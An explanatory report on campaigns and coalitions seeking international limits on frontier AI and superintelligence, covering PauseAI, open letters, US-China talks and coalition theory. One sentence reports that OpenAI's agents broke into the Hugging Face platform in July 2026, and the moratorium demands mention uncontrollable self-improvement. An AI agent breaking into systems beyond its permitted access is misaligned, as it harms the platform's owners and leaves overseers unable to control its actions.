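# Building and holding together coalitions that campaign for international limits on AI development

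## What campaigns for limits on AI are, and how coalitions work

Campaigns for international limits on AI try to get governments to agree to ban the building of some AI systems or allow it only under certain conditions. They mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Much of the campaigning began in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made the technology familiar to the public. Campaigners' concerns include human extinction, lost jobs, autonomous weapons, data centres' water use and the scraping of artists' work. No single group seems large enough to persuade a government alone, so the groups need allies, who often disagree with them on nearly every other issue.

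### What the campaigns ask for

Campaigners have proposed four kinds of limits on AI. A prohibition of superintelligence would ban a kind of system that, by most accounts, nobody has built yet, and would leave today's products on sale. A moratorium on frontier AI would halt development until stated conditions were met, so companies would immediately have to stop training their next models. Red lines would be agreements between governments to ban particular uses or abilities everywhere, such as AI control over the launch of nuclear weapons, while other development continued. A coordinated slowdown would let everyone continue development at an agreed pace.

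The best-known proposal to slow AI development came from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 he proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said that development needs to slow, while Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the idea, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*. Campaigners for a full halt therefore make their case while some company executives are asking for something milder.

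*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) offers a draft of how a halt would work in practice. A group of states, led by the United States and China, would cap the scale of AI training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that go into training a model). Since the parties don't trust each other, they would track AI chips and verify what the owners use them for. The agreement would also outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, but people would keep access to current, safe AI applications. Scher and colleagues concede two large problems, which are that the political will does not exist and that new development methods could weaken the scheme. A cap on computation becomes less effective as developers find ways to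 train equally capable models with less computation.

### Who is campaigning

PauseAI, founded in 2023, calls for a pause in frontier AI development. It is a confederation of groups in 17 countries, according to a report on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. Its chief executive is Maxime Fournes, a former deep learning engineer. ControlAI, a non-profit based in London, focuses mainly on legislators, briefing them and then asking them to publicly back a prohibition of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit best known for its open letters, including the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and the 2025 statement against superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, where Scher and his co-authors work, has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI for about two decades and now argues for an international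 halt.

Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up the newest of these campaigns, Pull the Plug, in Britain at the end of 2025. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, a demand that leaves open what the assemblies would decide. It has about 300 members and, its organisers said, an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. It favours direct action, which other AI campaigns have rejected.

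### Why the United States and China matter most

Companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI, so a treaty that left out either country would not cover much of the most advanced development. Each government also treats the other's progress as a reason to keep going. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

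The American position has shifted considerably. In mid-September 2026 President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX". Within days the American and Chinese governments had held their first AI talks, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a separate channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, a much looser sense than the campaigners'. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

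Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. A day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further detail on what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

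The US and China kept competing throughout. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. So the administration accepts talks about risk, and possibly some bilateral rules, but rejects global regulation and intends to stay ahead. Congress may take a different approach, since Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. One Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called on X for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but one member's post does not amount to party policy.

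China's public position is steadier and easier for a campaigner to quote. Its foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and wants the United Nations at the centre of it, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", in the words of the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). These statements don't commit China to slowing its developers. A coalition can fairly quote both governments on human control, but it can't claim that either backs a moratorium.

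The White House had said that the next exchange in the dialogue would take place by November. On 10 November, Bessent confirmed that preparations were under way and said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents then discussed AI at a summit in Shenzhen, which was not a session of the dialogue. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece of 24 November, still described the session as upcoming. Taiwan's UDN, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date as the 27th, but no second outlet seems to have confirmed this. Whether the session took place remains unconfirmed.

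### Coalitions and signature lists

A coalition is a group of separate organisations that act together for a shared goal while each keeps its own identity, money and leadership. Margaret Levi and Gillian Murphy, who studied the alliances behind the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization, emphasise in *Coalitions of Contention* (2006) that these organisations combine resources to bring about change.

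People who sign a statement owe nobody anything afterwards. They haven't agreed to a budget, a spokesperson or a position on later events. This is why lists of signatures can span the whole political spectrum, and why a long list is weak evidence that the people on it could work together. An organisation that formally joins a coalition (a member group) makes a harder commitment, because it lends its name to decisions that nobody had thought of when it joined, and its own supporters will hold it answerable for them. Between general meetings, a steering group drawn from the members usually makes those decisions.

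Sidney Tarrow, a political scientist at Cornell University, sorted coalitions in *The New Transnational Activism* (2005) by how long the cooperation lasts and how involved their members are. His examples came from other movements, so the last column gives the AI cases that fit his categories most closely.

| Type | Duration | Involvement | Nearest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Short | Low | Opposition to a US bar on state AI laws, 2025 |
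| Event | Short | High | London march, February 2026 |
| Federated | Long | Low | PauseAI's national groups, with reservations |
| Campaign | Long | High | None for frontier AI |

The opposition to a mid-2025 proposal in Congress is a domestic example of an instrumental coalition. The proposal would have stopped American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Child-safety groups, unions and AI safety organisations lobbied against it in parallel, and the Senate voted it down 99 to 1. Most of these groups did not need to agree on anything else.

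The London march took more joint work. PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised it together. It went past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind and finished with an assembly where people discussed their fears in small groups. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that about 300 people attended at the peak and that Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. That is small for London, though a PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen. A march requires little agreement beyond a shared demand. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction, while another speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Fournes told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all arrived at "slow down".

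PauseAI fits the federated type only loosely. Its national groups cooperate over years and run their own activities, but they share a name and a demand, so they look more like branches of one organisation than a coalition of separate organisations, such as a union and a church.

The table gives no example of a campaign coalition, in which different organisations commit staff and reputation to one goal for years, because nobody seems to have built one for frontier AI. The closest example is Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Supporters of an international agreement on frontier AI are likely to need this type of coalition, because the agreement would probably take years to negotiate.

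### What research finds about formation and survival

Nella Van Dyke and Bryan Amos found in their review of the field, *Social Movement Coalitions* (2017), that coalitions form more readily when groups already have social ties, compatible beliefs and identities, suitable organisational structures and enough resources, and when the political environment gives them reason to work together. For campaigns to limit AI, the most important part of that environment is a shared threat.

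In an earlier study of protest on nine American college campuses between 1930 and 1990, Van Dyke found that local threats tended to bring together groups from the same movement. Alliances across movements came with larger threats that affected several constituencies at once. AI looks like one of these larger threats, and alarming news does bring people in. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They reached 681 in the week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. But those are individuals, and joining is a much bigger step for a trade union or a diocese. Different groups also see different threats in AI. The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a countryside charity, grew from 400 to 4,000 as it campaigned against data centres,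 and many of those supporters may have no opinion about superintelligence.

Prior ties matter because an invitation from a stranger is easy to ignore. People who have worked in two movements can vouch for each side to the other and explain why a phrase that sounds harmless to one will offend the other. Fred Rose, who studied alliances of American unions with peace and environmental groups, called these people bridge builders. Lurken is an obvious candidate because she came from climate activism and told Transformer that there were "good points" on both sides of the dispute between campaigners who fear extinction and those who care about present harms.

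Money helps a coalition by paying for a coordinator, without whom routine work such as answering emails often goes undone, but groups that depend on the same few donors also compete for their money. Several AI campaigns get their money from people in the technology industry, which may be hard to explain to a partner whose main complaint is about that industry.

Members' beliefs can be compatible without being identical, but members have to tolerate each other's reasons and methods. The methods are often harder to tolerate. By October 2026, Pull the Plug activists had disrupted an industry dinner, and some of them had come from climate groups known for blocking roads. Fournes called that sort of direct action "extremely counterproductive" because he expected it to turn the public against the whole movement. The two groups could set this difference aside for one Saturday in February, but a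 permanent coalition would need a rule about it.

Internal arrangements seem to matter more for keeping a coalition together than for forming one. Levi and Murphy distinguished event coalitions from enduring ones, and Tarrow, building on their work, listed what helps a coalition last: a shared account of the problem, trust, commitments that other members find credible, a way to manage differences, and benefits that only members receive. A frightening news story may create a shared account of the problem, but it doesn't create the other four conditions.

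These findings give an organiser a decent list of conditions whose absence should worry them, but they are weak at predicting which coalition will hold. Most of the studies are histories of particular cases, heavily American, and researchers more often start from coalitions that formed than from proposed ones that nobody joined. Threat and trust tend to occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects. After a coalition collapses, it is also easy to conclude in hindsight that its members' beliefs were never compatible. Scholars have studied how coalitions survive less than how they form, and the general findings offer little guidance on a coalition whose opponents can accuse it of working for a rival state.

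## Agreeing on a demand that unlike groups can sign

Before organisations can campaign together, they need a short text they can all sign. Its wording determines who can join and limits what a spokesperson can later claim the members want. Between September 2025 and September 2026, campaigners and AI company employees published five texts on limiting AI. The texts differ widely in what they would stop and in who was willing to sign them.

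### Five texts and what each wording costs

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October, and Bloomberg covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). On 4 March 2026 the institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 29 September, a group of civil society organisations called for a global moratorium. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group that signed the joint statement, reprinted it in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call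 for Global Moratorium* (2026).

| Text | What would stop | Until when | Whom it would bind | Who signed | Who stayed away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | Uses and behaviours of AI that governments have yet to choose | No end; agreement due by end of 2026 | All advanced AI providers, through governments | Over 300 public figures and 90 organisations, including US lab staff and Chinese institutes | Unions and churches: none on the list of organisations |
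| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in | Unspecified | 71,390 signatures by July 2026 | Heads of leading AI companies: none among the names announced |
| Pro-Human Declaration, March 2026 | Superintelligence, self-replicating AI, legal personhood for AI, exploitation of children and more | For superintelligence, the same two conditions; otherwise no end | Mainly AI companies and their executives | 908 people and 313 organisations by November 2026 | Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whom the organisers left out |
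| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Does not apply | Nobody; a request to the US government | 1,224 AI company employees, nearly half from Anthropic | Staff of Musk's xAI |
| Moratorium statement, September 2026 | Development, deployment, financing and sale of frontier AI | Five conditions | Governments, companies and investors | Over 60 organisations and experts | AI safety is missing from the fields the signers list as theirs |

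The superintelligence statement is about thirty words long, and most people give up nothing by signing it, because the product it would ban doesn't exist. Several signers wanted more AI of other kinds. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called for rapid development of tools that help cure diseases, according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signers also include Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

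The statement's weakness is that it contains no test for superintelligence, so a company can always claim its next model doesn't qualify. It also doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus. Signers already read it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but the headline of the press release that quoted him announced a call for a prohibition.

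The Red Lines organisers left even more open. They offer examples but endorse no specific red line, and they expect scientists and diplomats to work out the list. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, as arguing that nations that can't agree on what to do with AI can still agree on what it must never do. This approach drew a wide range of signatories, including PauseAI, OpenAI's chief scientist, the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, a Beijing government-linked safety institute and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, but the text they signed contains no specific measure that a minister could vote for.

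"Pacing the Frontier" is the most carefully hedged of the five. Its signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) identified the wording that made the letter easy to sign. The employees asked for preparation instead of action, chose "pace" over "pause", and didn't spell out the danger of extinction. He thought this was about the best available trade-off between how much a letter can say and who will sign it.

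Nearly a quarter of the signers (267 of 1,134) still withheld their names at the launch, according to a count by the GitHub user akrolsmir in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The mild wording had another drawback for anyone hoping to build a wider coalition on it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A digital rights group or a union will reasonably ask why it should sign something that a company it wants to regulate helped write.

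The moratorium statement asks the most. Governments would halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI and start negotiating a binding agreement, companies would stop work at once, and investors would pause their funding. The halt would last until five conditions were met:

1. Independent assessors certify advanced models before release, including their containment and shutdown mechanisms.
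2. Companies disclose their spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests.
3. Companies carry out human rights and environmental checks along the whole supply chain, with civil and criminal liability for failures.
4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun containment.
5. Governments impose strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

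Someone who worries only about extinction needs the first and fourth conditions and has little reason to hold out for the fifth. The signers also define frontier AI by its potential to cause "severe or widespread harm", which is much harder to check than a cap on training computation. And because they want sales to stop, they would have to explain to many people why those people should lose a product they use at work. The demand has more than 60 backers, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. That is respectable for a demand this strong, though far below the Declaration's total.

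A vaguer text doesn't necessarily attract more organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* has 33 principles and 313 organisations behind it, while the Red Lines call, which commits its signers to no particular prohibition, had a little over 90 by July 2026. Part of the explanation is probably money and effort, since the institute was also spending up to $8 million on advertising about AI. Another part is that the version of the Declaration signers saw says they "agree with the spirit" of the principles, so nobody has to defend all 33.

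### A meeting in New Orleans and a march in London

The Pro-Human AI Declaration came out of several in-person workshops and a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, where the participants ratified it. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute explained in Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration* that the organisers invited unions, religious groups and other civil society groups and deliberately left out industry figures such as Altman and Musk. More than 40 organisations backed the text when it appeared in March. But Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, is now among the best-known signers.

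The result looks like a package deal. It repeats the October statement on superintelligence almost word for word and adds principles that other participants cared about more: family and community bonds, religious liberty, children's development, data rights, and a fair share of the wealth AI creates. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies praised the principles for putting AI to work for the family and the American worker (Hardin 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). He could praise them on those grounds without having a view on when superintelligence might arrive.

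A group that supports a package of demands may not have agreed to every one of them. The press release lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest American union federation, as a supporter. On the same day, the Tech Institute published its own statement, which backs the "spirit" of the principles, repeats their five headings, and adds eight policies, beginning with stronger labour rights and collective bargaining. The statement doesn't mention superintelligence, so a spokesperson who told a senator that the AFL-CIO wants superintelligence banned would be claiming more than the federation agreed to.

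On 15 September the institute brought the coalition to Washington for a "Pro-Human Assembly", where Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other and both attacked the power of the technology companies. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) found that speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but much less on what those should be, with Sanders and Bannon furthest apart on China. Sanders also said he would introduce a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. The Declaration's signers have already nominally endorsed that idea, so the bill is a fair test of how many will support an actual ban.

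PauseAI and Pull the Plug organised the London march of February 2026 without a joint declaration. They kept their separate demands and agreed on a route, a date and a list of speakers. Global Action Plan, an environmental group coordinating protests against data centres across Britain that weekend, supported the march. Many marchers talked about water use. Transformer also spoke to picture-book illustrators angry about the copying of their work, and to a musician who wanted to license legitimate uses of AI instead of banning it. Most of those asked had not followed that week's big AI story, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

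The march's open invitation reached people well outside the usual AI policy circles, which would be hard to do with a drafting meeting. But the only shared position PauseAI could show a minister afterwards was the words "slow down". The New Orleans group has a text, a growing list of members and at least one further event. A wealthy institute paid for and organised these, however, so the comparison doesn't show whether drafting first is the better method.

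### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

In constitutional law, an "incompletely theorized agreement" is one in which people settle on what to do without reconciling their reasons. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed using such agreements in AI policy where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. One precedent they cite is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose drafters did not need to agree on where rights come from.

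"Pacing the Frontier" shows how much signers' reasons can differ. One OpenAI employee who signed opposes stopping AI development and looks forward to a galaxy full of superintelligences. Another, Micah Carroll, wants the world to have the option of an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that readers will take "address emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while some signers mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought the employees were right to use it. Soares's complaint has some force, because people who hear only a request for better security may be satisfied with that.

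Stix and Maas wrote about a divide that still runs through these campaigns, between people who worry mainly about extinction and people who work on present harms such as surveillance, biased decisions and lost jobs. The two camps differ on how probable a disaster must be before it justifies drastic action, and on whether the failures of today's systems are evidence about far more capable ones. They also compete for attention, because each can see the time a minister spends on the other's concern as time lost to its own. Stix and Maas thought the gap was smaller than it looked. They argued that surveillance and automation would get worse as AI improved, and that a society already in turmoil would cope less well with later dangers.

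By September 2026 several rights organisations were talking about both the existing and future harms of AI. Fight for the Future has campaigned against AI in surveillance and warfare for years. Its director, Evan Greer, said nobody should trust the industry's billionaires but people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. In Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), she demanded rules covering both harm already done and future harm. On the same day the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned governments and companies of "existential risks" and asked for action grounded in human rights law, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. The moratorium's signers listed a possible threat to humanity's existence alongside fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs.

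This is real movement, but most of it came within a few weeks of an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and the executives' own calls to slow down, and it could fade as news coverage does. The rights groups also kept their own remedies, such as liability and due diligence, when they began to use the language of extinction. Other groups have not adopted that language. In July 2026 two networks of civil society organisations from Africa, Asia and Latin America described AI as deepening "neocolonial structures" and objected that a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. A moratorium on development would leave that share unchanged, so these networks would probably want the demand to address ownership or access before they signed.

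A group's reasons for concern often shape which remedy it supports, so the method works best for measures that both camps can use. Stix and Maas suggested limits on military AI, an area where the two camps had already cooperated. Both camps can also use independent testing before release and legal liability for developers, which appear in both the Declaration and the moratorium statement. It is harder to persuade a group that works on present harms to support a prohibition of superintelligence alone, because that gives the group nothing to report to its supporters. This may be why the Future of Life Institute put the same clause alongside 32 others five months later.

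### A worked example

Suppose an AI safety group, a trade union, a church, a human rights body and an environmental group are looking for a common demand. They consider four texts, each more specific than the last. The organisations and their answers are invented, but the objections are ordinary.

| Demand | Safety | Union | Church | Rights | Environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments should agree on red lines for AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
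| No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| A moratorium on training any model larger than today's | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| A draft law with a numerical cap, inspectors and a military exemption | Yes | No | No | No | No | 1 |

Every group accepts the red lines, since each can imagine its own. The environmental group rejects the superintelligence ban because its supporters joined to fight data centres, and the ban would leave all the existing centres running. It supports the moratorium, which would reduce demand for new ones. But the union rejects the moratorium because its electricians build data centres. The church can't sign it either, because its assembly approved a statement on human dignity and the staff have no authority to go further until the assembly meets again next year.

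The draft law is the only text that a legislature could pass, but only the safety group would sign it. The human rights body won't accept the exemption for military systems, which the sponsor added because the bill would otherwise fail. The environmental group objects that the cap limits only the computation used in training, so a company could still build as many data centres as it liked to run existing models.

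The organisers can win some members back by adding to the demand, but each addition gives the other members something new to object to. A guarantee of work for the electricians might persuade the union to back the moratorium, which would raise the total to four. But if the union also asks for the right to bargain over AI in every workplace, the church may hesitate, because it employs many people in its schools and hospitals.

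The five could also all sign the red lines while the safety group, the rights body and the environmental group campaign for the moratorium as well. Among real organisations, PauseAI signed the Red Lines call although it wants far more. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* records that the Nigerian group that backed the September moratorium had signed the Red Lines call a year earlier. This works as long as nobody presents the red lines as all that the moratorium campaigners want.

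### When somebody has to draft the law

One objection to agreements of this kind is that they last only until somebody writes a bill. A law needs a definition, a threshold, an enforcer, penalties and exemptions. Organisers leave these details out because including them would lose signatures. Once a bill is drafted, the members have to argue about them while their opponents watch, and the vote may be weeks away. Stix and Maas accepted much of this, and warned that such agreements can be brittle because nobody has established where the agreement ends. They thought the worst outcome was agreement on principles so broad that they produce no policy and also discourage members from discussing their differences.

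One argument for a loose agreement is that legislators pass the laws, and each member group can support a bill, stay quiet or propose amendments when the time comes. Cooperation this loose was enough to help defeat the bar on state AI laws in 2025, but that is weak evidence that it would be enough to win a moratorium. Those groups only had to block a proposal, which people can do for incompatible reasons, while supporters of a treaty have to agree to the same text.

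Agreement can become more detailed after the launch. The Red Lines organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six areas of risk came up each time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is encouraging, but the organisers are describing their own events, and people who attend a workshop on red lines tend to favour them. "Loss of control" is also only a broad heading, so somebody still has to decide which capabilities count and how an inspector would test for them.

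Stix and Maas's own answer to this objection was to tie the agreement to a concrete measure from the beginning, which seems right. The objection is strongest against texts that leave the measure open, like the Red Lines call, and weaker against texts that leave only the reasons open. Before publishing anything, an organiser can ask each prospective member about the clauses any bill would need, such as whether the military is exempt and whether existing models stay on sale. Some will drop out at that point, but they would have done so anyway once there was a bill.

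### The Red Lines deadline

The Red Lines signers urged governments to have an agreement "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. But even if every step of the organisers' own plan had worked, the year would have ended with treaty talks and no treaty in force. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February and that a UN dialogue in Geneva in July would produce a clearer set. By December, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them.

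Governments have not met the deadline and, with about a month left, almost certainly won't. The organisers' account of their progress up to July 2026 lists workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but no state that had adopted a red line in response. The closest governments have come is a non-binding call by more than 20 leaders in September, which sets no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. A resolution inviting negotiations is still possible in theory, but nothing public suggests that one is close.

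The deadline helped convey urgency and gave diplomats a reason to reply. In January it will become a liability, because the organisers will have to ask several hundred eminent people to approve a new one, change the text without asking them, or leave an expired demand on the website. The superintelligence statement has no deadline, so its organisers avoid this problem, but there is also no date after which anyone can hold a government to account for ignoring it.

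## Why members leave a campaign they think serves one power

Organisations that have signed the same demand can still fall out over which government it helps. Opponents of a campaign may claim that it serves a great power, and this claim does the most damage when some members come to believe it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused several such disputes among left-wing and anti-war groups. For two of these disputes, there are enough public statements to check who objected to what.

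### Directed, funded, amplified or merely useful

People who say a campaign serves one power may mean that a government directs it, by deciding what it says or who runs it, or that a government funds it, openly or through intermediaries. They may also mean that a government spreads the campaign's message through state media or covert accounts, or only that a government benefits because the campaign's success would hold back a rival.

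| Claim | What would establish it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A power directs the campaign | Instructions, minutes or insiders' testimony showing that officials settled its positions or picked its leaders | The campaign and the government hold the same view |
| A power funds it | Bank records or grant agreements that trace money back to the government | A donor who does business in the country |
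| A power amplifies it | Repeated coverage in state media, or accounts that investigators have traced to the state | Many anonymous accounts sharing its posts |
| A power benefits from it | A comparison of what each power would gain or lose if the campaign succeeded and if it failed | An official welcoming the campaign |

Documents or witnesses could settle whether a government directed, paid for or amplified a campaign. A claim that the campaign would benefit one government is harder to settle because it depends on predicting what governments would do if the campaign won. Almost any policy that restrains one government helps its rivals a little. If the United States alone halted frontier AI development, Chinese developers would gain time to catch up, however honest the American campaigners were.

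None of the claims implies the others. A foundation close to a government may pay for a campaign and never ask what it does with the money. Party loyalists on a steering group can follow their party's line without anyone paying them. A government's amplification of a campaign is evidence of what the government wants, but the campaign may know nothing about it. Accusers have a reason to blur these claims, since it is easiest to argue that a campaign benefits a government and most damaging to say that a government directs it. A campaign therefore has to work out which claim it is answering. Publishing its accounts is a good reply to the claim that a government funds it, but doesn't help against the claim that its work benefits that government.

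### What makes members suspicious

Few members see the evidence that would settle these claims, so they judge by what they can see, beginning with the campaign's demand. A demand that binds only one side, rather than every rival power on the same terms, looks partisan, although often the reason is that people campaign where they can vote. In February 2022 the Stop the War Coalition, a British anti-war campaign, said that it focused on the British government and endorsed neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian regime (Stop the War Coalition, *UK*). An independent British peace group would have written much the same thing, and so would a front organisation, meaning a body that appears independent but that a party or government controls. The focus on Britain therefore does little to help an observer tell the two apart.

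Members can infer more from a campaign's silence about one side's acts when it has already condemned similar acts by the other side. They learn nothing when a group that never comments on wars ignores one, but if a group issued a statement on Iraq within hours and has said nothing about Ukraine after a month, they can reasonably expect it to explain why.

Undisclosed money creates a different problem, because members can't rule out any suspicion about who provided it. Pull the Plug's anonymous funder may have good reasons for wanting privacy, but a union or church that is considering an alliance with the group can't check them.

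When officials appear on stage at a campaign event, it shows that their government finds the event useful, but not that it controls the organisers. Any campaign for a treaty has to talk to officials. Members are likely to worry more if the officials always come from the same side.

A campaign's wording can also match state media without having been copied from it. State media may have copied the campaign, or both may have picked up the phrase elsewhere, so it helps to know who published it first and how unusual it is. For example, Xi Jinping and many Western campaigners talk about keeping AI under human control, an idea they could have reached independently.

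Several of these signs together look worse than one, but they may have a single cause. A group that campaigns only against its own government will tend to make one-sided demands and say less about the rival government, and the rival's broadcasters will tend to quote it. A suspicious member may count these as three separate pieces of evidence when they all follow from the group's choice of target.

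### Leaving, complaining or starting again

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, which gives complaints more time to work.

A coalition member that suspects the campaign favours one power can raise the matter privately, propose an amendment or criticise the leadership in public. It can also leave in stages, first taking its name off one statement, then sending nobody to meetings, then resigning. Its complaints carry more weight when the other members believe it might leave. Loyalty may keep it in the coalition for years, particularly if its staff have friends there or it was a founding member.

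For coalitions, Hirschman's scheme needs to be extended to cover members who leave and set up a rival body, as parts of the Japanese movement against nuclear weapons did in the 1960s. A rival makes it easier for other members to leave because they have somewhere to go. The two bodies then compete for the same donors and for the attention of the same officials.

Hirschman also noticed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would have been the most effective at complaining. Something similar could happen in a coalition if the members who insist on criticising both powers leave. The remaining members would mind one-sided statements less, and the next statement may well be more one-sided. Members who leave because they believe the campaign benefits one power can therefore make that belief more accurate.

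Groups with the most to lose at home may tend to leave first. A political party can lose votes, a union can lose members and a charity can lose donors, while a small activist group whose supporters already distrust their government may lose nothing. A party in a country that borders the rival power has the most obvious reason to worry. This is a hypothesis, and an obvious alternative is that the members who disagree most strongly leave first, however much they would lose by staying. The two are hard to tell apart because the members under the most pressure at home often also hold the strongest views.

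### How one departure can lead to nine more

Members also watch each other. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using the example of a crowd that might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

Suppose a coalition has ten member organisations, and each will leave once a certain number of others have left. If these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the member with a threshold of 0 leaves first. Its departure is enough for the member with a threshold of 1 to leave, those two departures are enough for the next member, and so on until all ten have left.

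If the second member's threshold changes from 1 to 2 and the others stay the same, the first member still leaves. But nobody now has a threshold of 1, so the departures stop there and nine members remain.

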